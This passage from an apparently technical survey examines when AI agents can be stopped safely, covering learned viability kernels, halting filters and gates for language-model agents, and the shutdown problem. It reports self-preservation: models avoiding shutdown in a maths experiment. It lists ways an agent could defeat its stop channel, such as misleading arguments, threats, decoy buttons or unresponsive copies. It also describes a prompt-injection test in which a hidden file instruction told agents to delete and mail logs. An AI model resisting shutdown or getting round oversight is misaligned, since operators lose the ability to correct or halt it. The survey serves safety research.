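All the methods above need a model or simulator of the system. Nobody has equations for a company's servers and customers, but there may be records of their past behavior. *Monotone Viability Learning* (MoViL), which Wang and Zhang published in November 2026, uses such records to carry out the elimination with a series of neural classifiers.

The data consist of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state, and whether a violation occurred. The first set contains every state without a violation. In each later round, a transition counts as a success if it caused no violation and its next state belongs to the previous round's set. A classifier then estimates the share of recorded actions that succeed at each state, and the method keeps the state if this share is at least 10%. A working control must therefore be common enough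 in the records, whereas the exact elimination only requires that one exist.

If the method deletes a state by mistake, it never restores it and may go on to delete other states that depended on it. It can still delete a wrongly kept state in a later round, so Wang and Zhang take particular care to prevent wrongful deletions. If at least n safe steps followed a state in a record, the method keeps that state in round n whatever the classifier estimates. Operators who want to rely on the final set have the opposite concern, since they would treat a doomed state that survives the last round as safe.

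Wang and Zhang prove a theorem about when the method works. Besides the three conditions for the limit of K(n), it requires that the same action in the same state always have the same result, and that the classifiers' estimates be nearly right at every state still under consideration. Suppose they are never off by more than 4 percentage points. With the 10% threshold, the theorem then guarantees two things in every round n:

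- The learned set lies inside K(n).
- The learned set contains every region in which at least 14% of the recorded actions at each state keep the system in the region without a violation.

If the rounds continued forever, the learned set would therefore lie inside the true kernel. In practice the number of rounds is finite, and no one can confirm the classifiers' accuracy at states the records barely cover.

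The researchers checked the method on a Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained it on 200,000 recorded transitions and compared the result with a separate grid calculation at 60,000 states. FVI and FISOR are two earlier learning methods, and FVI also received the car's equations of motion. Overlap is the number of states in both the learned and reference sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

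| Method | Overlap with the reference | Doomed states labelled safe | Safe states labelled doomed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL is the most accurate overall, and it matched a method that was given the equations in about a sixty-fifth of the time. But for deciding whether a stop is safe, the most important column is doomed states labelled safe, where FISOR did best. The 0.42% also suggests that the theorem's conditions did not hold everywhere, although the reference is itself a numerical approximation. The method stopped after 20 to 23 rounds, or about two seconds of driving, which was enough for the car because accuracy had levelled off after about ten.

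Wang and Zhang then used the learned sets to control agents in 17 benchmark tasks. Eight involved simulated robots that had to run or circle within limits, and nine involved driving in traffic. An agent first proposed an action that imitated the best low-cost recordings. If another pair of networks scored the action as at least 99% likely to lead to a viable state, the agent took it. Otherwise, it chose whichever of ten candidate actions had the lowest predicted cost.

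MoViL stayed within the permitted cost on all 17 tasks and had the lowest average cost of seven methods. Of the other methods, GSCO also met every limit but earned less reward on average, while LSPC earned more on the driving tasks but its average cost there exceeded the limit. These limits are looser than a requirement to stay in K, because each attempt could accumulate a cost of 10. MoViL's average was about 0.3 to 0.4, so some attempts still included violations. The fallback doesn't guarantee safety either, since the lowest-cost action of the ten may still lead out of the kernel.

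Logs of a software agent's past runs could serve as the recorded data, but they mostly record what the agent did, while takeover depends on what its successor can do. If nobody ever rolled back a half-finished migration, the logs contain no evidence that rolling back works. To learn a kernel for stopping, operators would have to stop the agent in many different states, on copies of the real system, and record the results.

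### What no algorithm can compute

For some simple systems, the exact elimination never ends. Suppose an error x doubles at every step and the controller can change it by up to 1:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1.

If K allows errors of up to 10 in either direction, K(1) allows 5.5, K(2) allows 3.25, and in general K(n) allows 1 + 9/2^n. The kernel allows errors of up to 1, but no round reaches it. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) gives this failure to finish in a finite number of rounds as the main reason why the exact calculation is difficult even for linear systems. Stopping after any number of rounds leaves an outer approximation, so guaranteeing safety also requires a controlled-invariant set, such as the set of errors of up to 1.

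Even checking whether a proposed set is control invariant can be hard. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) proves this for polytopes described by their faces. A single state with no suitable control refutes the claim that a polytope is control invariant, but no known method can confirm every true claim quickly, and none exists unless P = NP. Computing the largest control-invariant set inside a polytope exactly is at least as hard, because the polytope is control invariant exactly when that set is the whole polytope. One source of difficulty is that polytopes with few faces can have very many corners; a cube in 30 dimensions has 60 faces and about a billion corners.

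No algorithm can compute the kernel for every system with unlimited memory. Let the state be the complete memory of a running computer program, and let K contain the states in which the program has not halted. The starting state is in the kernel exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that computed kernels for all such systems would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

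The impossibility applies only to proving that a state is safe, which is the proof someone wants before stopping an agent. When each state has finitely many controls, the elimination eventually removes every doomed state, just as running a program that halts eventually shows that it halts. But if a state hasn't been removed yet, we can't in general tell whether it will be removed later, just as we can't tell whether a program still running after a million steps will run forever.

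Real computers have finite memory, so their kernels are computable in principle, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8,000,000,000) possible states, which is too many to enumerate. Restricting the agent until a simple certificate exists is more practical. Suppose an agent starts in the shelter and may take only actions that somebody can undo, in reverse order and in time, without leaving K. The record of its actions is then a plan for returning to the shelter from any state it reaches. This avoids computing a kernel, but somebody still has to test that the undo procedures work.

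## Tests on language-model agents: is halting always a safe action?

Researchers have begun to put safety filters around language-model agents, and they disagree about what happens when a filter halts one. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) assume that halting is always safe. In their model, the action HALT hands control to a human and, from any state where no harm has yet occurred, leads with certainty to a safe state that the system never leaves. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) similarly assumes that blocking a single action has no external effect, so it can never break a policy that the agent has obeyed so far.

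Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act can cause harm. If a guardrail makes an AI system refuse to answer while it is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, the car hits the obstacle.

### What the assumption does to the kernel

If HALT leads safely to rest from every state in K, the set of states where no harm has occurred, then the capture basin and the viability kernel both equal K, and harm is avoidable from every state in it.

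In the database example, halting is not safe at P and Q, where nobody can save the data. Whether it is safe at M and H depends on what HALT means. Withdrawal loses the data from either state, but an immediate takeover can save the data from both.

We can make the assumption true by counting more states as harmful. Suppose HALT starts a closing procedure that runs without the agent, and we label every state outside the capture basin {O, M, N} as harmful. HALT is then safe from every remaining state. Baheri and Wei also require harm to be permanent. The larger set of harmful states meets this requirement if leaving K is permanent, because no control leads into the basin from the rest of K. The method can therefore handle agents that are dangerous to halt, but only after someone has worked out which states allow a safe stop.

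If halting is safe in every state, the designer must still decide which other actions to permit. Baheri and Wei prove that a filter which permits only HALT has zero risk, but call it "safe and useless". They therefore look for a filter that forbids as little as possible while keeping the risk within a budget.

Other work on agents also assumes that halting is safe. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) treat a block as the end of a task, so the organisation loses only the value of that task. They also recommend that all agents stop by default if the component that checks actions becomes unavailable. An outage would then halt every agent at once, including any halfway through a migration. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) defines a set of controls as sound if every action that goes ahead satisfies all of them, so holding an action back is safe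 by definition.

Tests of whether agents stop often use tasks that are safe to halt. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) halts GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini during a server check that only reads information, so a halt leaves nothing half-changed. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) instructs agents to quit when they can't rule out bad consequences for any action they might take next. An agent at M that doesn't know which database is intact meets this condition, but quitting would lose the data.

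### Certifying a filter from logs

Baheri and Wei want a guarantee that still holds if the language model is replaced. The model's state is the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies, which can grow without limit. They instead describe the state with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent has permission to write, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has already run. Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call, such as "read" or "delete".

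The logs of past runs show how often each next state followed each pair of state and action. These frequencies may differ from the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei consider every set of probabilities within a distance β of them, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences:

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of possible next states (at least two), R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of these confidence sets excludes the truth. With 4,000 observations, two possible next states, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. The calculation can then move 3.2 percentage points of probability from the better outcome to the worse one, so an action that failed in 1% of the logs is treated as failing 4.2% of the time.

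The logs are not a random sample, because what an agent tries next depends on what happened before. Baheri and Wei handle this by fixing n for each pair before looking at the data and using only the first n observations. If a pair has fewer than n, its confidence set contains every distribution over the next states that the engineer considers possible. An action that never appears in the logs is therefore treated as if it led to the worst of these distributions.

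The last step is a worst-case recursion. Let B(n, x) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within n steps from state x. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after a halt. For every other state, B(0, x) = 0 and

B(n+1, x) = max over permitted u of (max over p in the confidence set of (sum over y of p(y) B(n, y))).

The first maximum is the worst case over the actions that the filter permits, and the second is the worst case over the probabilities consistent with the logs. If the result for the starting state is at most ε after T steps, then with confidence 1 − δ, any agent behind the filter has at most a probability ε of causing harm within T steps. This holds even for an agent that uses its entire transcript to look for a way around the filter. Operators can swap in a new model without recalculating if the tools, the permissions, the environment and the chosen facts stay the same.

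Baheri and Wei build the filter by first permitting every action in every state. They then forbid one action in one state at a time, but never HALT, until the bound is within the budget. At each step, they prefer to forbid actions whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of usefulness.

The method estimates the result of every action from data except HALT, which it assumes has a single possible next state. The confidence set for HALT therefore contains only that state. If HALT could also lead to harm and the logs contained no halts, its worst case would be certain harm. Every filter permits HALT, so the bound would be 1 everywhere and no filter would qualify. Operators would need logs of halts, as they would to learn a kernel for stopping.

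### What the filter achieved

Baheri and Wei first checked the certificate on a 7-by-7 grid with a harmful block of nine cells in the middle. They set the true probabilities themselves, so they could calculate the exact risk. Using 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, they obtained a filter with a certified risk of 0.072 over 16 steps. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. In 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget. The method is conservative, so the certified risk was well above the true risk and the filter blocked about half of all state-action pairs.

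Baheri and Wei's second environment was a file-system sandbox in which the agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a production directory. The agent did harm if it gained write access to that directory before confirmation and then wrote or deleted something, or if it deleted something elsewhere and then sent a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler filter, which treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent subject to it always caused harm. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of pairs, and the adversarial agent subject to it never caused harm.

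They then used this filter, without refitting it, on the scripted agent and six versions of the open language model Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each at two levels of randomness). In 39 of 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, it prompted the model to try again, and it halted the episode at the fourth blocked call in a row. The table covers five of these seven controllers.

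| Controller | Harmful episodes, no filter | Harmful episodes, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, not random | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, not random | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, not random | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

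Without the filter, the highest harm rate was 84.7%, for one of the two controllers not shown. With it, none of the seven controllers did harm in a total of 1,050 episodes, which puts their average harm rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model also succeeded more often with the filter, because after the filter blocked its premature attempt to gain access, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

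This is strong evidence that the filter blocks the harms it was built to block, but the sandbox can't test whether halting is safe because it counts every halt as a safe outcome. The four facts that describe its state leave out unfinished work, so it has no state like M. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always halted before finishing the task, so it had a perfect safety record.

The certificate also depends on the *Markov assumption* that, given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript provides no further information about what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the next state also depended on the state before the current one. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the sandbox. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a dependence in four of seven pairs.

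The test looks back only one step and only covers situations in the logs, so it can show that a list of facts is inadequate but never that it is complete. Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small violation raises the bound. If the history can change the next-state probabilities by at most η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. Over the sandbox's ten calls, an η of 0.01 could therefore raise the bound by 0.05, which is the sandbox's whole risk budget.

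A missing fact, such as how full the queue is at M, could be what makes halting dangerous. The test wouldn't reveal this, because HALT leads to the same safe state whatever came before.

### Policies that blocking can enforce

Ray asks what a *gate* can achieve if it inspects each action before the agent carries it out and then allows or blocks it. A policy here is a set of permitted sequences of actions. Enforcing it means never letting a violation through and never interfering with a sequence that obeys the policy. A *safety policy* is one where every violation becomes definite at some particular action. For example, the policy "transfer no more than a fixed sum to any recipient per day" is broken by the transfer that exceeds the limit. Ray's theorem is:

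A gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety policy and the gate can recognise which finite sequences have not yet broken it.

This assumes that at least one sequence obeys the policy and that the gate judges the relevant facts correctly. If the policy is a safety policy, the gate can enforce it by blocking exactly those actions that would make a violation definite. If it is not, some endless sequence breaks the policy even though the agent could still have gone on to obey it at every point. The gate therefore has to allow each step, and so it allows the whole violation.

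Ray's counterexample is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An agent that pays and then does nothing forever breaks this policy, but the violation never becomes definite. The gate can't block the payment, because the agent may be about to confirm it. Once the payment goes through, the gate can't reverse it or make the agent confirm it.

This is the same problem as the refund promised "eventually", which no constraint set K can express. A deadline turns the promise into a safety policy, such as "a confirmation is among the next ten actions after every payment". A gate can enforce this policy by allowing nine other actions after a payment and then blocking everything except a confirmation. But if the agent never proposes a confirmation, the gate blocks forever. Ray's model counts this as compliance because the record it uses to determine violations omits blocked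 actions, but the customer still has no confirmation. If the deadline is a date, such as Friday, it can also pass while the gate is blocking the agent's actions.

Something therefore has to act after the payment, so the state is outside the shelter even though a short closing procedure would settle it. Ray notes that a more powerful monitor can hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation and then release both. If the payment can't wait, a component other than the agent needs the authority to send the confirmation.

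Ray states that treating a block as having no effect ignores delays, retries and what the agent learns from being blocked. To see whether these matter, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate, using a 7-billion-parameter agent that faced hidden malicious instructions. When a 3-billion-parameter model judged the actions, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. On some tasks, blocking evidently led the agent to act differently, with a worse result. Baheri and Wei's bound allows for this because it covers anything an agent might do after a block.

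When a judge makes mistakes, it matters even more whether blocking is safe. Ray calibrated 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions to miss at most 5% of violations, and every judge met that target only by blocking everything.

### When refusing to act causes the harm

Pandya and colleagues want a guardrail that recovers from danger instead of only refusing. An agent never observes the true state of the world, only text descriptions such as a web page or a list of distances to obstacles. A language model encodes the recent descriptions and actions as an internal representation z. The safe set is a viability kernel made up of these representations instead of real states.

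The same text can describe several real states, only some of them safe. Pandya and colleagues mention the stricter definition, which requires safety in every state the text could describe, but they use a single best estimate of the state. Their safe set can therefore include a situation like {M1, M2}, where no single action is safe in both states.

They compute the set by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Let ℓ be the distance to failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. If action a leads to the real state s′ and the representation z′, its value should satisfy

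Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min(ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)).

The second term is the smaller of the margin right after the action and the best margin the agent can still maintain later. The first term has little weight, since γ is 0.99, but it makes repeated updates converge. A negative value means that failure will follow even with the best later actions, so the guardrail replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. The simulator supplies ℓ during training, so the guardrail learns from actual collisions and overspending, but after training its only input is the text.

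Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in this way and called it ReGuard. In the main test, it read a description of a simulated road and steered a car left, right or straight ahead. The car moved at a constant speed and had to avoid two obstacles and the edges of the road. Training for this task also rewarded reaching the far end. The comparison includes a guardrail with full access to the true state and two general models without special training.

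| Guardrail in control of the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text thus cost ReGuard about eight percentage points of success. More seriously, it overestimates how often it can recover. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which it then failed to recover, and let the rest through as safe. Anyone using it to check whether a stop was still possible would often get a false yes. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and the method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which few software agents have.

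Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and the simulation ended whenever it predicted one. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but the car reached the goal no more often than without it. They point out that it "cheats", because a real car keeps moving when its software stops responding. The failure rate was low because the simulation ended before a collision could happen, so it isn't evidence that stopping was safe.

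Giving LlamaGuard a good recovery policy barely helped. It checked only one action ahead, so it often flagged danger too late for the car to recover.

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. An agent that refused to act would have left the cart over budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model from which ReGuard was trained. Eight carts are far too few to rank the methods. Whether doing nothing is safe also depends on the default control. It would be harmless if the shop required a fresh approval before charging the customer, but no such software change would make it safe for a car that is already moving.

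### Newer tests that interrupt agents partway

The agents in these studies were small or are now old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A better model doesn't change what happens when nobody acts at M, but it may clean up better after an interruption. Three works from November 2026 examine interruptions more directly.

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that control simulated robots from camera images and written instructions. They let the original model begin a task and then handed control to a version trained not to perform it. Some of these versions avoided the forbidden task when they controlled the robot from the start but finished it when they took over midway. Others left it unfinished and dropped what the robot was holding.

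| Model in control after the handover | Finished the forbidden task | Physical incident, such as a dropped object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the forbidden actions (GradDiff) | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0% |

Five of the seven retrained versions caused more incidents than the original model did by carrying on. All five would have scored better than the original on a test that measured only whether the robot finished the forbidden task.

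Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, teaches the robot to keep its arm still and its gripper unchanged. Before training, they checked that holding still from a range of intermediate states would neither complete the task nor cause an incident, and they used SAFI only on tasks that passed. In effect, they tested whether those states were in the shelter for a robot that holds still. The 0% therefore applies to tasks where holding still was already known to be safe.

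Software agents also halt without being told to, for example when their code fails partway. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps where agents act by writing blocks of code. If a block fails at its third call, the first two calls have already taken effect. They replayed 200 such failures and compared the databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. The rate is 24.6% when weighted to represent the full collection of failures (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

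In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the rest, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 agents repaired the damage before the run ended. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and only a few came from 2026 models. Some of the new mistakes might also have happened without the failure. Still, the result is consistent with Grigorev's lost database, where the cleanup caused most of the damage.

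This matters for any stop that relies on cleaning up. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. To revert them, the successor has to know which actions took effect. A simple check for repeated calls is not enough protection. Trofimov and Novikov found that such a check caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

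The assumption that HALT reaches the safe state in one step idealises the software as well as the world, because a halt may not stop every action. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command, and the software immediately reported that it had aborted. In all three trials, the command kept running and completed its effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in five agent frameworks, actions running in parallel could take effect while the agent was supposedly paused for a person's decision.

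None of these experiments deliberately halts a current frontier agent at each step of a consequential task and measures what follows. Researchers could do this by copying the whole system at every step, stopping the agent in each copy, and recording the harm when nobody acts, when a closing procedure runs, and when a successor takes over. They could then use the steps that passed to estimate the shelter, the capture basin and the kernel, at least for that successor and the duration of the test.

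## Whether the agent lets itself be stopped: what kernel membership leaves out

Most of the experiments on halting assumed that the agent would halt. The viability kernel depends on the constraint set, the available controls and the rule for the next state, and none of these indicates what an agent will do when somebody tries to switch it off. An agent may be safe to stop without being willing to stop, or the reverse, so we have to assess safety and willingness separately.

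The easy case is a database agent that waits at N and halts when told to. It is both safe and willing.

An agent can resist being stopped even when stopping it would harm nobody. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Shutting down would only have left some problems unsolved. Yet o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

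An agent can also try to stop when stopping is dangerous. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, and making shutdown so hard to achieve that the AI settles for useful work unless it becomes dangerously capable. One risk Conitzer raises is that people come to depend on such a system, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way to shut itself down.

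An agent may be impossible to stop safely and also unwilling to be stopped. In a scenario adapted from Perez, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Suppose the agent also resists being halted. Even if the operators succeed in halting it, the plants take days to recover, and people have no other supply. The operators should still halt the agent, because otherwise the plants would stay down longer, but no way of halting it avoids the harm.

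### Why an agent might interfere with its own off switch

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley says that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it behaves as if it did, so the argument does not depend on whether machines have minds.

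The agent can leave the button alone, in which case it expects somebody to press it with probability g, or it can lower this probability to f or raise it to h. By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the button pressed will reliably try to cause it.

If g is 50% and f is 10%, interfering raises the chance of the agent's preferred outcome from 50% to 90%. Most of the theorem's six conditions are ordinary consistency requirements, such as transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. The most contestable condition is that the agent does not mind the act of interfering in itself. The setting also assumes that interfering takes no effort or resources.

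The theorem would not apply to an agent without any preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent searches for facts and, between two runs of the same length, prefers the one in which it finds more. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. If its preferences are transitive and complete (it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them), it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one.

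The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and regards a final step in which it finds nothing as no better or worse than shutting down immediately. It then prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to postpone the shutdown by one step. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

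In all three theorems, the sequence of events ends when the agent shuts down. For the database, the sequence "O, M, shutdown" would end before the queue overflows. This is fine for an argument about what agents do before shutdown, but it means the theorems don't cover whether a stop is harmless.

The theorems apply to an agent that foresees the overflow and wants to avoid it. This agent prefers not to be switched off at M, so if it meets the theorems' other conditions, it tries to prevent this for the customers' sake. Keeping an agent in states where stopping is harmless removes this reason to resist, but has no effect on an agent that resists because it wants to find more facts.

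### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes what happens after shutdown in its model. An agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides how to respond. The result has utility U for the human, where zero is neutral. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does.

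An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *obedient*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents it has created shut down with probability one.
- It *ensures vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- It is *cautious*: the expected utility of shutting down is at least zero.

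Such an agent leaves the human no worse off than neutral on average. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, the vigilant human requests it and the agent obeys. The result is therefore at least as good, on average, as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an average value of at least zero.

Carey and Everitt included caution because an obedient agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ever ask it to stop. The database agent could do this by taking the shortcut to H, where the service depends on constant relaying. If only the agent can relay, the operators' off switch still works, but using it would bring down the service.

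Caution is the condition closest to "safe to stop", but it applies only to the average outcome. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 a shutdown leaves the human 10 units better off than neutral, and in the other case it leaves them 500 units worse off. The average is +4.9, so the agent counts as cautious. If K excludes the loss of 500, an agent that can reach this case is not always safe to stop. The definition also doesn't specify who takes over after a shutdown or what they can do. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off an agent may achieve little if it has handed its work to others.

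Their model has a single request, but they point out that it can be applied separately at each step. Depending on the kind of stopping, the shelter, the capture basin or the kernel could then serve as a stricter, more specific version of caution. None of these sets represents anything like obedience or vigilance.

Both of these matter even if the agent always does what the human wants. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what they said. It shuts down exactly when it should, but the user has no control over it, and it would fail a user who simply wanted to be obeyed.

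The definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who knew this utility could have the agent maximise it directly. They suggest approximations, such as rewarding actions whose effects are small or reversible.

### Thorstad's objection

Thornley's theorems do not by themselves show that agents will resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad asks whether the theorems support the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request in such cases.

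Thorstad's main objection is that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change an agent's choice, because it is evidence that continuing may have terrible results. It also means that interfering with the button would defy somebody's wishes, so an agent that cares about those wishes is no longer indifferent to interfering, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

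Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubted that anyone could confirm that the aversion was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if agents were otherwise disposed to ignore such warnings and cause catastrophes. He argues that imperfect alignment doesn't imply such a disposition, and gives the example of a dog that doesn't always obey its owner but won't eat him.

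Thorstad also argues that the experiment with the maths problems is weak evidence. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but remained at 72% for Grok 4. Giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. A follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in all three models it tested by explaining how to comply. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to come from unclear instructions. This explanation fits less well with a result Perez points to, in which most models resisted more when the same instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's messages.

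The objection succeeds against the claim about catastrophes, which does need further premises about what agents value. It is less reassuring for somebody who has to rely on stopping a particular agent. That person needs evidence that the agent will comply, since resistance in even 2% of runs would matter. A gap in the argument that the agent will resist does not provide that evidence.

Some proposed solutions also make agents less useful. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two steps to collect coins on a grid, and can press a button that delays its shutdown by three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, so it often gives up a coin. Adding more coins that only a long run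 can reach increases the loss without limit.

If the operators should decide how long the agent runs, they may be glad that it has no preference. The lack of a preference is a more serious problem if the agent's job includes keeping itself running, for example by restarting after a crash.

### Making the stop channel part of the state

An alternative is to leave the agent's preferences alone and restrict its actions. The *stop channel* is the means by which a stop command is issued, reaches the agent and takes effect. Add a variable c to the state, with c = 1 if the channel works and c = 0 if it doesn't. "Works" means that an authorised person can issue a command and that it will take effect within a stated delay, whatever the agent does. The new constraint set is

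K′ = the pairs (x, c) with x in K and c = 1.

An agent that disables the channel now leaves K′ immediately, even if no customer has lost any data. An action that makes losing the channel unavoidable takes the system out of the kernel of K′, just as the gamble at M takes it out of the kernel of K. The table lists four actions the database agent might take at N if it had wider permissions.

| Action at N | Next state in K′? | Next state in the kernel of K′? |
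|---|---|---|
| Revoke the operators' access | no | no |
| Schedule a change of passwords that nobody can cancel | yes | no |
| Schedule a change that the operators can cancel in time | yes | yes |
| Schedule a change that only the agent can cancel | yes | only if the agent's own controls count |

The last row shows why the kernel must be computed with only the controls available to whoever takes over. If it includes the agent's controls, the channel may survive only because the agent could choose to save it.

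K′ is too strict in requiring the channel to work even after the agent is off, when nobody needs it. If the operators' passwords expire unless somebody renews them, the channel eventually fails under the default control, so there is no shelter and withdrawal never counts as safe. We can fix this by requiring c = 1 only while the agent is running. A scheduled password change then doesn't rule out a safe stop, provided the operators know about it and can switch the agent off first.

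With this addition, a filter that keeps the system in the kernel of K′ also protects the operators' ability to stop the agent. The agent may have an incentive to disable the channel, but the filter replaces any action that would do so. This works only if the model of the channel is correct, all of the agent's actions pass through the filter, and the filter keeps working.

### Persuasion and other ways around the model

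Thornley lists several of the ways an agent might make the channel fail: hiding behaviour that people would dislike, arguing misleadingly against a shutdown, making promises or threats, getting other agents to block the button, building a decoy button, and creating versions of itself that don't respond to the real button. A model that leaves out any of these may count a state as safe after the operators have lost control.

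Persuasion is probably the hardest to include, because the people who issue the command are part of the channel. Predicting whether they would still press the button requires a state that includes what they know and believe, and a filter that predicts how each message would change this. A worst-case model avoids this prediction but may be too strict to use. If any message might persuade the operators never to stop the agent, every state in which it can write to them, even just to report on its work, is outside the worst-case kernel.

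Operators can reduce the problem by giving the authority to stop the agent to someone who has no contact with it and relies on records it can't edit. Here too, removing a permission is better than predicting how the agent would use it.

People also fail to use channels that work. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Other passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. In a study of 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, Perez found that nobody stopped the system in 972, although a stop was available in 340 of those. Resistance by the system was an issue in only two of the 1,213. But only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, so this is weak evidence about how agents behave.

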